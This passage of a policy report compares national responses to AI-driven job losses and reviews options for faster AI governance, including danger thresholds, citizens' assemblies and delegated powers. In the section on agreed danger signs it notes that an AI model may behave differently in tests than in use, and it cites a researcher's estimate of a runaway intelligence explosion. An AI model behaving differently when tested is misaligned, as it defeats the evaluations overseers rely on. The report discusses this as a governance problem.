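| Full and prompt unemployment benefit | Local offices | An instruction, but only for insured people who already qualify |
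| Plans for responding to large-scale job losses | Officials | An instruction |

The first measure is the strongest, but it has a large gap. A bank may not need anyone's approval to buy software that answers its customers' calls, so no official would have to assess the project. Also, when a project scores badly, the reviewers have to arrange help for the workers but don't have to reject the project.

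Local officials also face conflicting demands. Under the same guidelines, they must continue "AI Plus", a national campaign to spread AI through the economy. More than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were already using AI by the end of 2025. Officials whose superiors want AI adopted have little reason to find that a project endangers jobs.

The guidelines name no sums of money. They leave local governments to carry out the work according to local circumstances, much as in the layoffs of the late 1990s. This time, however, the government has begun before the layoffs. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the economist Cai Fang likewise argues for putting institutions in place before the impact arrives. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government institute, goes further and suggests regulating job cuts that bring no benefit to society.

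### What the Chinese courts decided

Chinese workers have firmer protection from an existing law. Under Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, an employer can dismiss someone with 30 days' notice if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Several employers argued that AI was such a change. Courts and arbitrators disagreed, because a company chooses to adopt AI, whereas the provision is meant for events such as a forced relocation.

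In April 2026, a Hangzhou court publicised a case in which a technology company told a quality-control supervisor that AI could do his work and offered him a lower post at about 40 per cent less pay. He refused, the company dismissed him, and the court found the dismissal unlawful. A worker who wins such a case can ask for the job back or take two months' pay for each year of service, twice the normal severance.

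These rulings bind the employer in each case and are the only measure in the five countries that has already forced a firm to pay because of AI. They protect workers less than the headlines suggest, though. Article 41 of the same law allows mass layoffs after a major technological innovation if a firm still has too many staff after changing their contracts. It applies to cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, and the employer must consult the staff and report to the labour bureau. A company may therefore find it easier to justify removing a whole department than one supervisor. Chinese courts also do not have to follow one another's rulings in the way British or American courts do.

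The rulings do not help workers whose fixed-term contracts run out or who never got a contract. In *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious*, Pak (2026) attributes employees' continuing anxiety to a sluggish economy and pressure from the country's top leaders to adopt AI.

### The bills in Congress

The American bill is much more specific than the Norwegian or Chinese documents, but it is only a bill. Unemployment insurance in the United States differs from state to state, and some states pay for as little as 12 weeks. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set national minimums:

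- Benefits would last at least 26 weeks.
- The weekly benefit would be at least 75 per cent of average weekly pay in the worker's best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum.
- That maximum could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week and the maximum benefit is $800, the lowest the bill allows, a clerk who earned $1,000 a week would get $750. A programmer who earned $2,000 would get the maximum, which is 40 per cent of the old salary. Benefits would thus replace the smallest share of pay for the highly paid office workers most exposed to AI.

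Benefits could last for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The national rate has been that high in only four periods since 1948, most recently in 2020. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs added one person to the unemployment count, the rate would rise by less than one percentage point. So a large, lasting fall in hiring could easily fail to trigger the extra weeks.

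The bill would also help people whom the ordinary insurance misses. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes "transition wages" for displaced workers who retrain and a jobseeker's allowance intended for anyone who would otherwise go without support, including gig workers. If the allowance covers people with no work history, it would be the part of the bill best suited to a hiring shortfall. Ron Wyden, the chief sponsor, has separately drafted a tax on data-centre operators to pay for helping workers.

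Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, states would have until January 2028 to meet the new minimums. That deadline is realistic given the trouble they had with benefit software in 2020.

The bill's prospects are poor. All four sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans control the Senate. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

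Six earlier bills on AI and work had sponsors from both parties. The best known, introduced by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner in November 2025, would make large companies and federal agencies report the jobs they cut and the vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. Almost no official statistics record those unfilled vacancies. The bill would cost little and would show whether AI is causing the missing jobs, but it would give no financial support to people who lose work.

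In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, proposed requiring the AI industry to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for training and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, lists endorsements from Raimondo and the heads of the Teamsters and a large teachers' union, among others. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) includes the Wyden bill among these rival proposals. The United States therefore has several detailed plans, but no body that brings unions, employers and both parties together to settle on one.

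Better unemployment insurance might not be enough. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping job losses would also require other policies.

### Britain's general-purpose benefits

Britain has prepared mainly by studying the problem and offering training. In January 2026 Keir Starmer's government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor the effect on jobs and advise ministers. It also set a goal of giving 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030, with courses that technology companies helped to design. The same month Jason Stockwood, the investment minister, told the Financial Times that people in government were discussing some form of universal basic income for workers in affected industries, though this was not official policy. In November Andy Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, where ministers can decide on such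 policies.

A British worker who loses a job to AI depends on the ordinary benefits. Contribution-based jobseeker's allowance pays less than £100 a week and lasts six months, which is very little by Danish standards. After that, or instead, the worker can claim universal credit, which is means-tested.

Universal credit has an advantage in this shock because graduates who have never held a job can claim it. A new furlough scheme based on payroll records would miss anyone no employer has hired. A single adult living at home can claim universal credit regardless of their parents' income. A single person under 25 gets about £340 a month, plus help with any rent, but nothing if they have savings above £16,000. The system can also take on people quickly, and about 950,000 applied in the second half of March 2020.

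The government also has a scheme for young people. Its November 2025 budget funded six months of paid work for people aged 18 to 21 who had been looking for work on universal credit for 18 months, so a 22-year-old graduate would have been too old to qualify.

### How the five responses compare

| | Decision lag | Binding force | New money | Who had a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Still running | Letter of intent | None announced | Government, unions and employers |
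| Denmark | No new national agreement planned | Existing laws and collective agreements | None specific to AI | Unions and employers, sector by sector |
| China | Almost 9 months from the promise, 25 from the first mention | Some duties for officials; firms only encouraged | No sum named | Party and ministries, with no independent unions |
| United States | Still running | None unless Congress acts | None unless Congress acts | Democratic senators, with union support |
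| Britain | Still running | Existing benefit law | Training and youth schemes | Mostly ministers |

China has moved fastest, in the narrow sense that it alone has issued new instructions that officials must follow. But those instructions are to assess and plan, which costs little and upsets few people. All five governments have so far avoided deciding who should pay for adjustment, the question that delayed it in the 1970s and 1980s. The two American proposals to tax data centres and AI companies address that question most directly, but neither has majority support.

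Of the five countries, Britain has the weakest institutional excuse for not doing more. Its cabinet could raise benefits in a single budget, without the 60 Senate votes Wyden needs or the agreement of eight organisations, but it has so far not found reason to use its full power to act. The editors' summary of *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass policies that would help workers today. That argument applies equally well to Britain.

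### Does flexicurity help people who are never hired?

Denmark, Sweden and Finland have no plans for a national agreement like Norway's. Danish and Swedish unions are relying on existing agreements and the EU's AI Act. Denmark's flexicurity system already covers people who lose their jobs to AI. A Danish accountant replaced by software next month would have better protection than one in any other country in this section, except perhaps Norway.

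It helps less with the hiring shortfall, because most benefits depend on past work. Denmark is unusual in making an exception for new graduates. People who finish a vocational or university course of at least 18 months can join an unemployment fund and draw benefits a month later without ever having had a job. But a reform that took effect in May 2023 cut the maximum period from two years to one. It also lowered payments for graduates without children, and for those under 30, payments now fall to about half the full rate after three months. Parliament wanted to push graduates into work faster, which makes sense when employers are short of staff, but it made the cut just as AI was beginning to affect the work that new graduates do.

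Easy dismissal may help outsiders in the job market a little. A firm that can easily dismiss a bad hire risks less by taking on a beginner, so Danish employers have less reason than French or Spanish ones to stop recruiting when they are unsure what AI will be able to do next year.

The larger difficulty is that flexicurity depends on vacancies. Benefits support people until the next job, and training makes them better candidates for it. If firms as a whole hire less, a better-trained candidate may get a job that someone else would have had. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this in an experiment across 235 French job centres, published in 2013. They varied the share of young, educated jobseekers who got intensive help with finding work. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of jobseekers in the same area who didn't. This displacement was strongest where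 jobs were scarce.

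## Do people accept fast decisions about AI? Polls, citizens' assemblies and delegated powers

Governments that have delayed decisions about AI cannot easily claim that the public wants them to wait. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

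| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the United States moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% / 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should American AI companies stop, slow down, keep up or speed up research and development? | 55% | 68% / 41% |
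| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should they stop or slow down powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% | Not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the United States developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% / 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% / 59% |

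CBS and Quinnipiac polls offered nearly the same four choices within two weeks, but their results differ by 22 points. Only Quinnipiac's question included a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it. People may accept a drastic step more readily when it comes with a condition, although different samples and a week of news could explain some of the gap.

None of the five questions was about whether the government should act faster, though other polls come closer to that question. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 per cent want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even among frequent users of AI, 62 per cent want more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57 per cent of registered voters said the Trump administration did not take the risks of AI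 seriously enough, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress.

A government can therefore also lose legitimacy by delaying. Years of consultation may preserve throughput legitimacy, but they weaken output legitimacy because people who want protection get none in the meantime. The Reuters/Ipsos figures partly reflect voters' general opinion of Trump, though a third of Republicans shared the criticism of the administration.

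Delay has so far done politicians little harm, because few people rank AI among their top concerns. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll commissioned by an advocacy group. But concern is growing quickly. When Navigator asked people to choose five priorities for the president and Congress, the share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, compared with 61 per cent for inflation.

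### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Americans have little confidence in politicians on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31 per cent approve of Trump's handling of AI and that 39 per cent trust neither party to do a good job. When Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts and 33 per cent a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 per cent.

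Support for an agency depends heavily on how the question is asked. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters in a Harvard/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice Navigator's figure, probably because Navigator's respondents could choose experts from outside government instead.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, is the best international comparison. In the median country, 53 per cent of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. The EU was the most trusted of the three despite being the slowest lawmaker, though people's general opinions of each power probably explain most of the gap. Pew conducted the survey in spring 2025, before the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI and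 the break-ins of 2026.

People's trust in their own government to regulate AI does not vary by type of democracy. Pew found that about two-thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia trusted their own country to do so, although Germany and the Netherlands share power widely and Australia has winner-takes-all elections for its lower house. The figure was 89 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Greece. The survey did not cover China, where direct questions overstate support for the government anyway.

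### Does a fair procedure make an unwelcome decision acceptable?

Psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether having a say makes a decision seem fairer. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students do a task with a target that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it fairer than those who never had a say. This is mildly encouraging for governments that have to act before they consult the public.

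People can judge a procedure fair and still reject its result, however. In a large set of survey and field experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision mattered far more. A clerk who loses a job to AI will probably care more about compensation than about having had a chance to comment on the bill.

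*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Americans discussed how ChatGPT should answer a girl facing a difficult personal choice. Participants then judged which of the values they had named were wiser, and 89 per cent agreed that the process and its outcome were fair even if their own value did not win. Edelman helped design the method. Nobody in the study stood to lose any money, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a decision that put them out of work.

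### Powers delegated to a regulator

A legislature can speed up decisions by setting the goal, limits and penalties once, then letting a regulator write and change the detailed rules. Enow suggests permanent expert bodies of this kind for AI, subject to audit and review.

Britain did this with interest rates. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won the election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set them. The law making this change took effect 13 months later. The government still chooses the inflation target, and in extreme circumstances the Treasury can take the power back for up to three months with Parliament's approval. Every government since has kept the arrangement.

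The EU already delegates a little of its AI policy. The Commission does not need a new law to change the computing threshold used to identify the largest models, but the European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object.

Regulators can be slow as well. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes giving an AI agency firm deadlines, with default rules that start automatically if it misses them. The proposal is modelled on American hazardous waste law. The Environmental Protection Agency had missed earlier deadlines, so in November 1984 Congress gave it a series of dates for setting treatment standards. If it missed the last one, the law would automatically ban companies from putting the remaining wastes in the ground. Companies dreaded the ban, so they had a reason to want the standards on time. The agency finished on the day of the last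 deadline, 8 May 1990.

When the standards were late, the EU instead postponed its high-risk duties, so companies lost nothing from the delay. Under a strict default the delay would have hurt them, although legislators could later repeal such a default. The timetable for AI may also be optimistic. Kornbluh cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that gives agencies six months to publish AI safety standards, whereas the waste standards took five and a half years.

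### Measures that start at an agreed danger sign

A legislature can also agree in advance on what officials will do if a particular warning appears, so that they can act without a new debate. Under Kelly's plan, for example, government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and decide which safeguards each level requires.

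Britain used a similar rule for fracking, which extracts gas by forcing fluid into rock. In April 2011 a test well near Blackpool set off an earthquake of magnitude 2.3. Twenty months later the government let the industry resume on condition that any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more during injection would stop the work for 18 hours. When the company Cuadrilla began fracking nearby in October 2018, it had to pause within two weeks. It asked for a higher limit, but ministers refused. After a tremor of magnitude 2.9 in August 2019 the regulator suspended the work, and that November the government halted fracking throughout England.

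The rule took 20 months to write, but each pause began at once. The rule worked partly because anyone with a seismometer could check the sign. AI has no sign that is as simple to check. Companies run many of the tests on their own models and decide who else may run them, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that evaluators brought in by the laboratories, using risk thresholds the laboratories define, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

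A badly chosen threshold can also be useless, a risk with both the computing threshold in Biden's order and the unemployment trigger in Wyden's bill.

### Emergency powers that lapse

Some dangers will not match any agreed warning sign. For these, a legislature could let a minister act immediately, for example by ordering a company to withdraw a model. The order would expire after a few weeks unless the legislature voted to keep it. The Danish and Swiss pandemic powers had end dates of this kind.

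The main danger is that renewal becomes routine. George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had set sixteen of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand.

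It also matters who renews a power. An American president can extend a declared national emergency each year without a vote in Congress. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 46 years later.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, want a global assembly to consider how fast AI should advance. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone would rather catch a stag together, but each hunter will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. In their view, laboratories and governments would slow down if they believed their rivals would too. That belief requires inspectors who can see what each laboratory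 is doing and a witness that every side trusts. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of companies and governments could be that witness.

Assemblies usually take months or years, so Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, proposes working at three speeds:

1. AI systems question very large numbers of people and draft a statement of what the public wants from AI, within months.
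2. People discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can replace the earlier text.

The first two stages have precedents. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week, and in 2022 Meta ran small-group discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. But both companies were consulting the public about their own products and could ignore the answers. Landemore concedes that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative group and have limited legitimacy.

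Taiwan has the best example of an assembly that led quickly to law. In March 2024 the government consulted a representative group of about 450 citizens online (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*). One concern was advertisements that used deepfakes of famous people to sell fraudulent investments. More than 85 per cent of the participants were happy with the resulting package of measures and the rest could live with it, according to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister. Officials consulted technology companies in April, and the cabinet presented its anti-fraud bills in May (Taipei Times, 2024). Parliament, in which no party had a majority, passed a law on electronic signatures that month and an anti-fraud act in July.

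Tang describes this as going from listening to law in two months. The signature law did take two months, but the anti-fraud act took about four, which is still fast. Tang also cites official figures showing that scam advertisements of this kind fell by more than 94 per cent, and calls the problem all but solved. Financial losses fell less. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that money lost to online scams fell by 50 per cent in the first year of Taiwan's wider anti-fraud campaign. Scammers have also kept trying. Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026).

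This was an easy subject to agree on because almost nobody defends investment fraud. Election deepfakes, which Taiwan regulated in 2023, are a harder subject. The law lets candidates ask the police to examine a video and then demand its removal, but legislators added safeguards for free speech. Lin (2026) found in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that nobody had reported an election deepfake through the official procedure in three years.

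A citizens' assembly can do harm if the government ignores its advice. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter". Its 150 members worked from October 2019 to June 2020, and in the summer of 2021 parliament passed a law much weaker than they had proposed. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. In a Belgian survey experiment with 3,102 people, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that political support rose when a government adopted an assembly's advice. Support was lower when the government rejected the advice than when it held no assembly.

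Another weakness of citizens' assemblies is that they disband. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the field's focus on random selection and deliberation, and argues for studying the lasting groups through which citizens act together. The Dutch union federations were such groups, and they could hold employers to a bargain, which an assembly of 450 strangers cannot do.

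An assembly also cannot handle an emergency. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* recommends that specialists diagnose technical incidents. The assembly would decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, then judge afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits. This seems the most practical role for an assembly, and it would fit well with powers that expire.

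### AI systems that estimate what citizens would approve

The fastest proposal replaces the discussion with a model that learns from people's earlier answers, estimates how each of them would judge a new measure, and adds up the results. A regulator could consult this simulated public in minutes. Edelman and colleagues want such systems to use a structured record of people's values and to provide reasons that outsiders can audit.

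When a model predicts whether citizens would approve a measure, small errors can reverse the result. Suppose 48 per cent would approve, but the model wrongly predicts opposition from 5 per cent of the supporters and approval from 15 per cent of the opponents. It is right about nearly 90 per cent of people, but it reports 53 per cent approval. Finding the mistake would require asking the public, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

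Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that a system extrapolating from old preferences is not accountable, and that people change their minds as events unfold. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to replacing real participation with simulations at all. The precedents are non-binding experiments and consultations, so there is no evidence yet that people would accept a decision that required sacrifices if it were made this way.

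### Which governments could adopt them

| | Consensus democracy | Majoritarian democracy | Authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated powers | Slow to agree, hard for one party to take back | Easiest to create and to take back | Agencies already have them, with little outside review |
| Agreed danger signs | Most useful here, since parties bargain once, before they know who will lose | Easy to enact and to drop | Easy to announce, but officials may hide the sign |
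| Powers that lapse | Coalition partners can refuse to renew them | The cabinet's own majority usually renews them | An end date is a weak limit |
| Citizens' assemblies | Fit the habit of bargaining, though parties and unions may resent a rival | The cabinet can adopt or ignore the result at once | Possible as advice on subjects the rulers choose |
| AI estimates | Possible as advice to negotiators | Possible as advice to ministers | Most tempting, since rulers learn opinions without an election |

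British fracking policy is an example from the majoritarian column. Liz Truss's government lifted the ban in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak's restored it the next month. In the United States, most of these measures would need a statute to last, and Congress rarely passes one quickly except after a shock like the September 11 attacks.

### When voters cannot remove the people who decide

All five proposals give influence to people voters cannot remove, such as regulators, evaluators, citizens picked by lot or the engineers who build a model. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. Americans' trust in independent experts does not resolve this objection, because the experts have not yet had to impose anything unpopular.

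Democracies delegate power to courts and central banks. Rost argues that this works because elected bodies can monitor what the experts do, judge their performance and revoke their powers. A parliament can revoke an AI regulator's powers as easily as a central bank's, but it would struggle to judge the regulator's performance. Anyone can look up the inflation rate each month, whereas a year without an AI disaster may mean the regulator did well or the country was lucky.

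The regulator may also depend on the companies it supervises for information and staff. The American government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. When companies know that much more than their regulator, a law that appears to give power to public experts may leave much of it with the companies. The same problem is more obvious in Landemore's plan, because its first stage relies on the companies' own models and platforms.

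In the United States a regulator can also have too little independence. The Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so voters can remove them indirectly by electing a new president, but a president can also dismiss them for enforcing the law. Kornbluh therefore wants Congress to write specific duties into the statute and let citizens and state attorneys general sue if the regulator fails to carry them out. Citizens still could not choose the regulator, but they could go to court to enforce duties set by their elected representatives.

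## How far the lessons of past shocks carry over to AI

Most earlier economic shocks damaged particular industries and left government largely unchanged. AI may spread faster, affect different workers and make governments depend on a few companies for information. It could also change how much governments need their own citizens.

### Bargaining with less time

The technology writer Azeem Azhar uses the term "exponential gap" for the way companies, workplaces and democracies fall behind as technology speeds up (Oxford Martin School, *Book talk with Azeem Azhar and Professor Ian Goldin*). In *Digitalization as a policy response to social acceleration*, Van Kersbergen and Vis (2022) describe the resulting dilemma, in which a government can either decide faster but less democratically, or keep its procedures and fail to solve the problem.

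In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The table applies that doubling rate to the time some governments took to make earlier decisions.

| Decision | Time taken | Growth in task length over the same time |
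|---|---|---|
| South Korea's tripartite accord of 1998 | 1 month | 1.1 times |
| China's generative AI measures | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| Denmark's labour market reform of 1993 | About 2 years | 11 times |
| The EU's AI Act | 37 months | 39 times |
| The Dutch wage bargain of 1982 | About 8 years | 13,000 times |

The last figure is not a forecast, but a bargain that took eight years would probably concern technology that nobody used any more.

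However, jobs disappear when employers adopt AI, and adoption is slower than technical progress. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose AI model correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results, so its response was late and inconsistent.

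A fast shock is hardest on consensus democracies whose unions, employers and parties have no regular forum for bargaining, or have one but cannot agree, as in the Netherlands in the 1970s. It is easier on countries such as Denmark, which need no new bargain each time AI improves because existing rules already cover the loss. Majoritarian cabinets could rewrite their laws every year, but have rarely used this speed to legislate on AI. There is strong evidence of rapid technical progress, but only weak evidence so far that jobs will disappear at a similar pace.

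Speed also shifts power within a government. Legislatures write rules for the future, so they struggle when nobody can predict it. In *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, van Kersbergen expects executives and courts to gain power at legislatures' expense. Aarhus University's *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?* cites Donald Trump's roughly 140 executive orders in the first 100 days of his second term as an example of acting quickly without Congress. GreenDeal-NET's *Speed vs. Legitimacy in EU Policymaking* says the European Commission has disregarded its own requirements for consultation and impact assessment in ten "omnibus" proposals since 2024. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties also came in an omnibus proposal.

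Some of the pressure to adapt quickly comes from governments' own choices. *The need for speed*, a study of Danish digital policy papers from 2015 to 2020, found that the policy papers presented rapid technological change as inevitable until mid-2018. Later policy papers focused more on influencing the technology than on adapting to it. A government that presses firms to adopt AI, as China's does, sets part of the pace of change.

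### Office workers instead of miners

British miners lived close together, and their union could threaten the power supply. Office workers are scattered across cities and suburbs, and if they strike against AI, their employers may be able to use AI to do some of their work. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike, but they had a strong union, and only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to any union. In Sweden, white-collar workers are now more likely than manual workers to be union members, so the Nordic countries at least have organisations that can bargain for office workers.

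Majoritarian democracies might treat workers such as accountants and programmers better than they treated miners or machinists. In Iversen and Soskice's theory, both large parties compete for voters near the middle of the income scale. Many accountants and programmers are at or above the middle, and educated people vote more often. If large numbers of these workers lost their jobs, both parties would have reason to respond. This prediction is untested, because no country has yet held an election after losses of that kind.

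Graduates might ask for the wrong help. Busemeyer reports in *Digitalization and the welfare state* that people whose jobs are at risk of automation tend to want compensation, such as higher unemployment benefit, while highly skilled and well-paid people prefer spending on education and training. Training does little when firms are hiring fewer people. Graduates may come to prefer compensation once their own jobs are at risk.

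Busemeyer also analyses a 2020 survey of about 25,000 people in 25 countries. Asked who should deal with the harmful side effects of technological change, 87 per cent named employers, 85 per cent the national government, 72 per cent trade unions and 66 per cent workers themselves. The share naming the government was high in nearly every country, while the share naming workers varied more. That variation did not follow the type of democracy, since Danes were among the most likely to hold workers responsible and Finns were the least likely. The survey predates ChatGPT, but it suggests that voters in both kinds of democracy expect their governments to act.

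Authoritarian governments have reason to fear unemployed graduates, who are easier to organise than scattered older workers. Students led China's protests of 1989. After unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds in Chinese cities reached a record 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the government stopped publishing the figure. It resumed in January 2024 with a measure that excluded students. Fear of unrest can lead a government both to prepare early and to hide evidence that its preparations are failing.

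### What only the companies know

The British government owned its coal mines, and workers' representatives sat on the boards of German ones, so both governments could find out what a pit produced and what it cost. But the two governments now learn about the newest AI mostly from the companies that make it. Nagar and Eaves think many governments' technical information is months or even years out of date. They suggest that governments open offices near the developers, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done; build laboratories inside government, as France has done; or join the agreements through which American and British testers share information.

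The gap could grow if AI companies automate their own research. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out that a company can improve its algorithms in secret, whereas everyone can see a new data centre being built. The company might also keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling them. Davidson puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better ones in a runaway loop, at around 50 per cent within five years. This is one researcher's judgement, and Davidson accepts that bottlenecks might prevent such an explosion.

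The countries that host the developers benefit most from this difference, whatever their type of government. The United States and China have more than 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Nagar and Eaves. China can order its companies to hand over information, though they may report what officials want to hear. Small consensus democracies, which knew their own industries well in the 1970s, now have less information than the US or Chinese government. The concentration of computing power is well documented, but there is less evidence of how much it delays decisions. The EU did, however, learn of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

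### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Democracies often recover from bad decisions. Britain scrapped the poll tax, and Denmark eased its cut in unemployment benefit. This ability helps much less if the first mistake does permanent damage, for example by leading to the release of a biological weapon.

Suppose one government gets 60 per cent of its first decisions right and later corrects three-quarters of its mistakes, so it ends up with the right policy 90 per cent of the time. A second government gets 75 per cent right at first but corrects only a fifth of its mistakes, so it reaches 80 per cent. The first government does better as long as mistakes are reversible. If they are not, corrections come too late, and the second government does better because it gets 75 per cent of its first decisions right, compared with 60 per cent for the first.

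Autocracies would benefit only if they got more of their first decisions right, and little in their record suggests they would. Very bad decades for income have been more common under autocracy than democracy. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town, and they told the public only after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation.

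When harm is irreversible, it matters more that the parties agree on safeguards before the danger appears. Consensus bargaining is well suited to this if it starts early enough, and a majoritarian cabinet can set safeguards whenever it chooses. The evidence is indirect because it comes from pandemics and nuclear accidents rather than AI.

### Fear of falling behind

Germany's slow closure of its mines did not threaten Britain, but a government that restrains its AI companies may worry that a rival will get ahead. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that industrial production used to be essential to national security only in major wars, when Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers. AI also has military uses in peacetime. Carvalho suggests that rivalry and the need for growth could lead governments to give AI companies looser rules than everyone else.

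Davidson wants democracies to develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do, but also wants an agreement with China ready in case a pause becomes necessary. Negotiating one during a crisis would take too long.

Rivalry gives more influence to presidents, ministers and security agencies, who can act in secret, and less to parliaments and unions. This changes a consensus democracy more than a majoritarian one. Rivalry could also help groups within small states to agree, since Katzenstein traced these states' habit of bargaining to a shared sense of vulnerability. The evidence is hard to interpret because politicians who oppose regulation for other reasons can cite a foreign rival. But the United States and China have very different types of government and give similar reasons for hurrying, so the type of government probably matters less here than a country's position in the AI race.

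### If states need their citizens less

Past shocks have sometimes changed political institutions. Nagar and Eaves recall an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made labour scarce and pushed up wages. In western Europe, workers gained power and feudalism weakened. In the east, lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger. The plague thus widened a small existing difference between the two regions' institutions. AI could weaken workers' bargaining power, because it would make many kinds of labour abundant where the plague made labour scarce.

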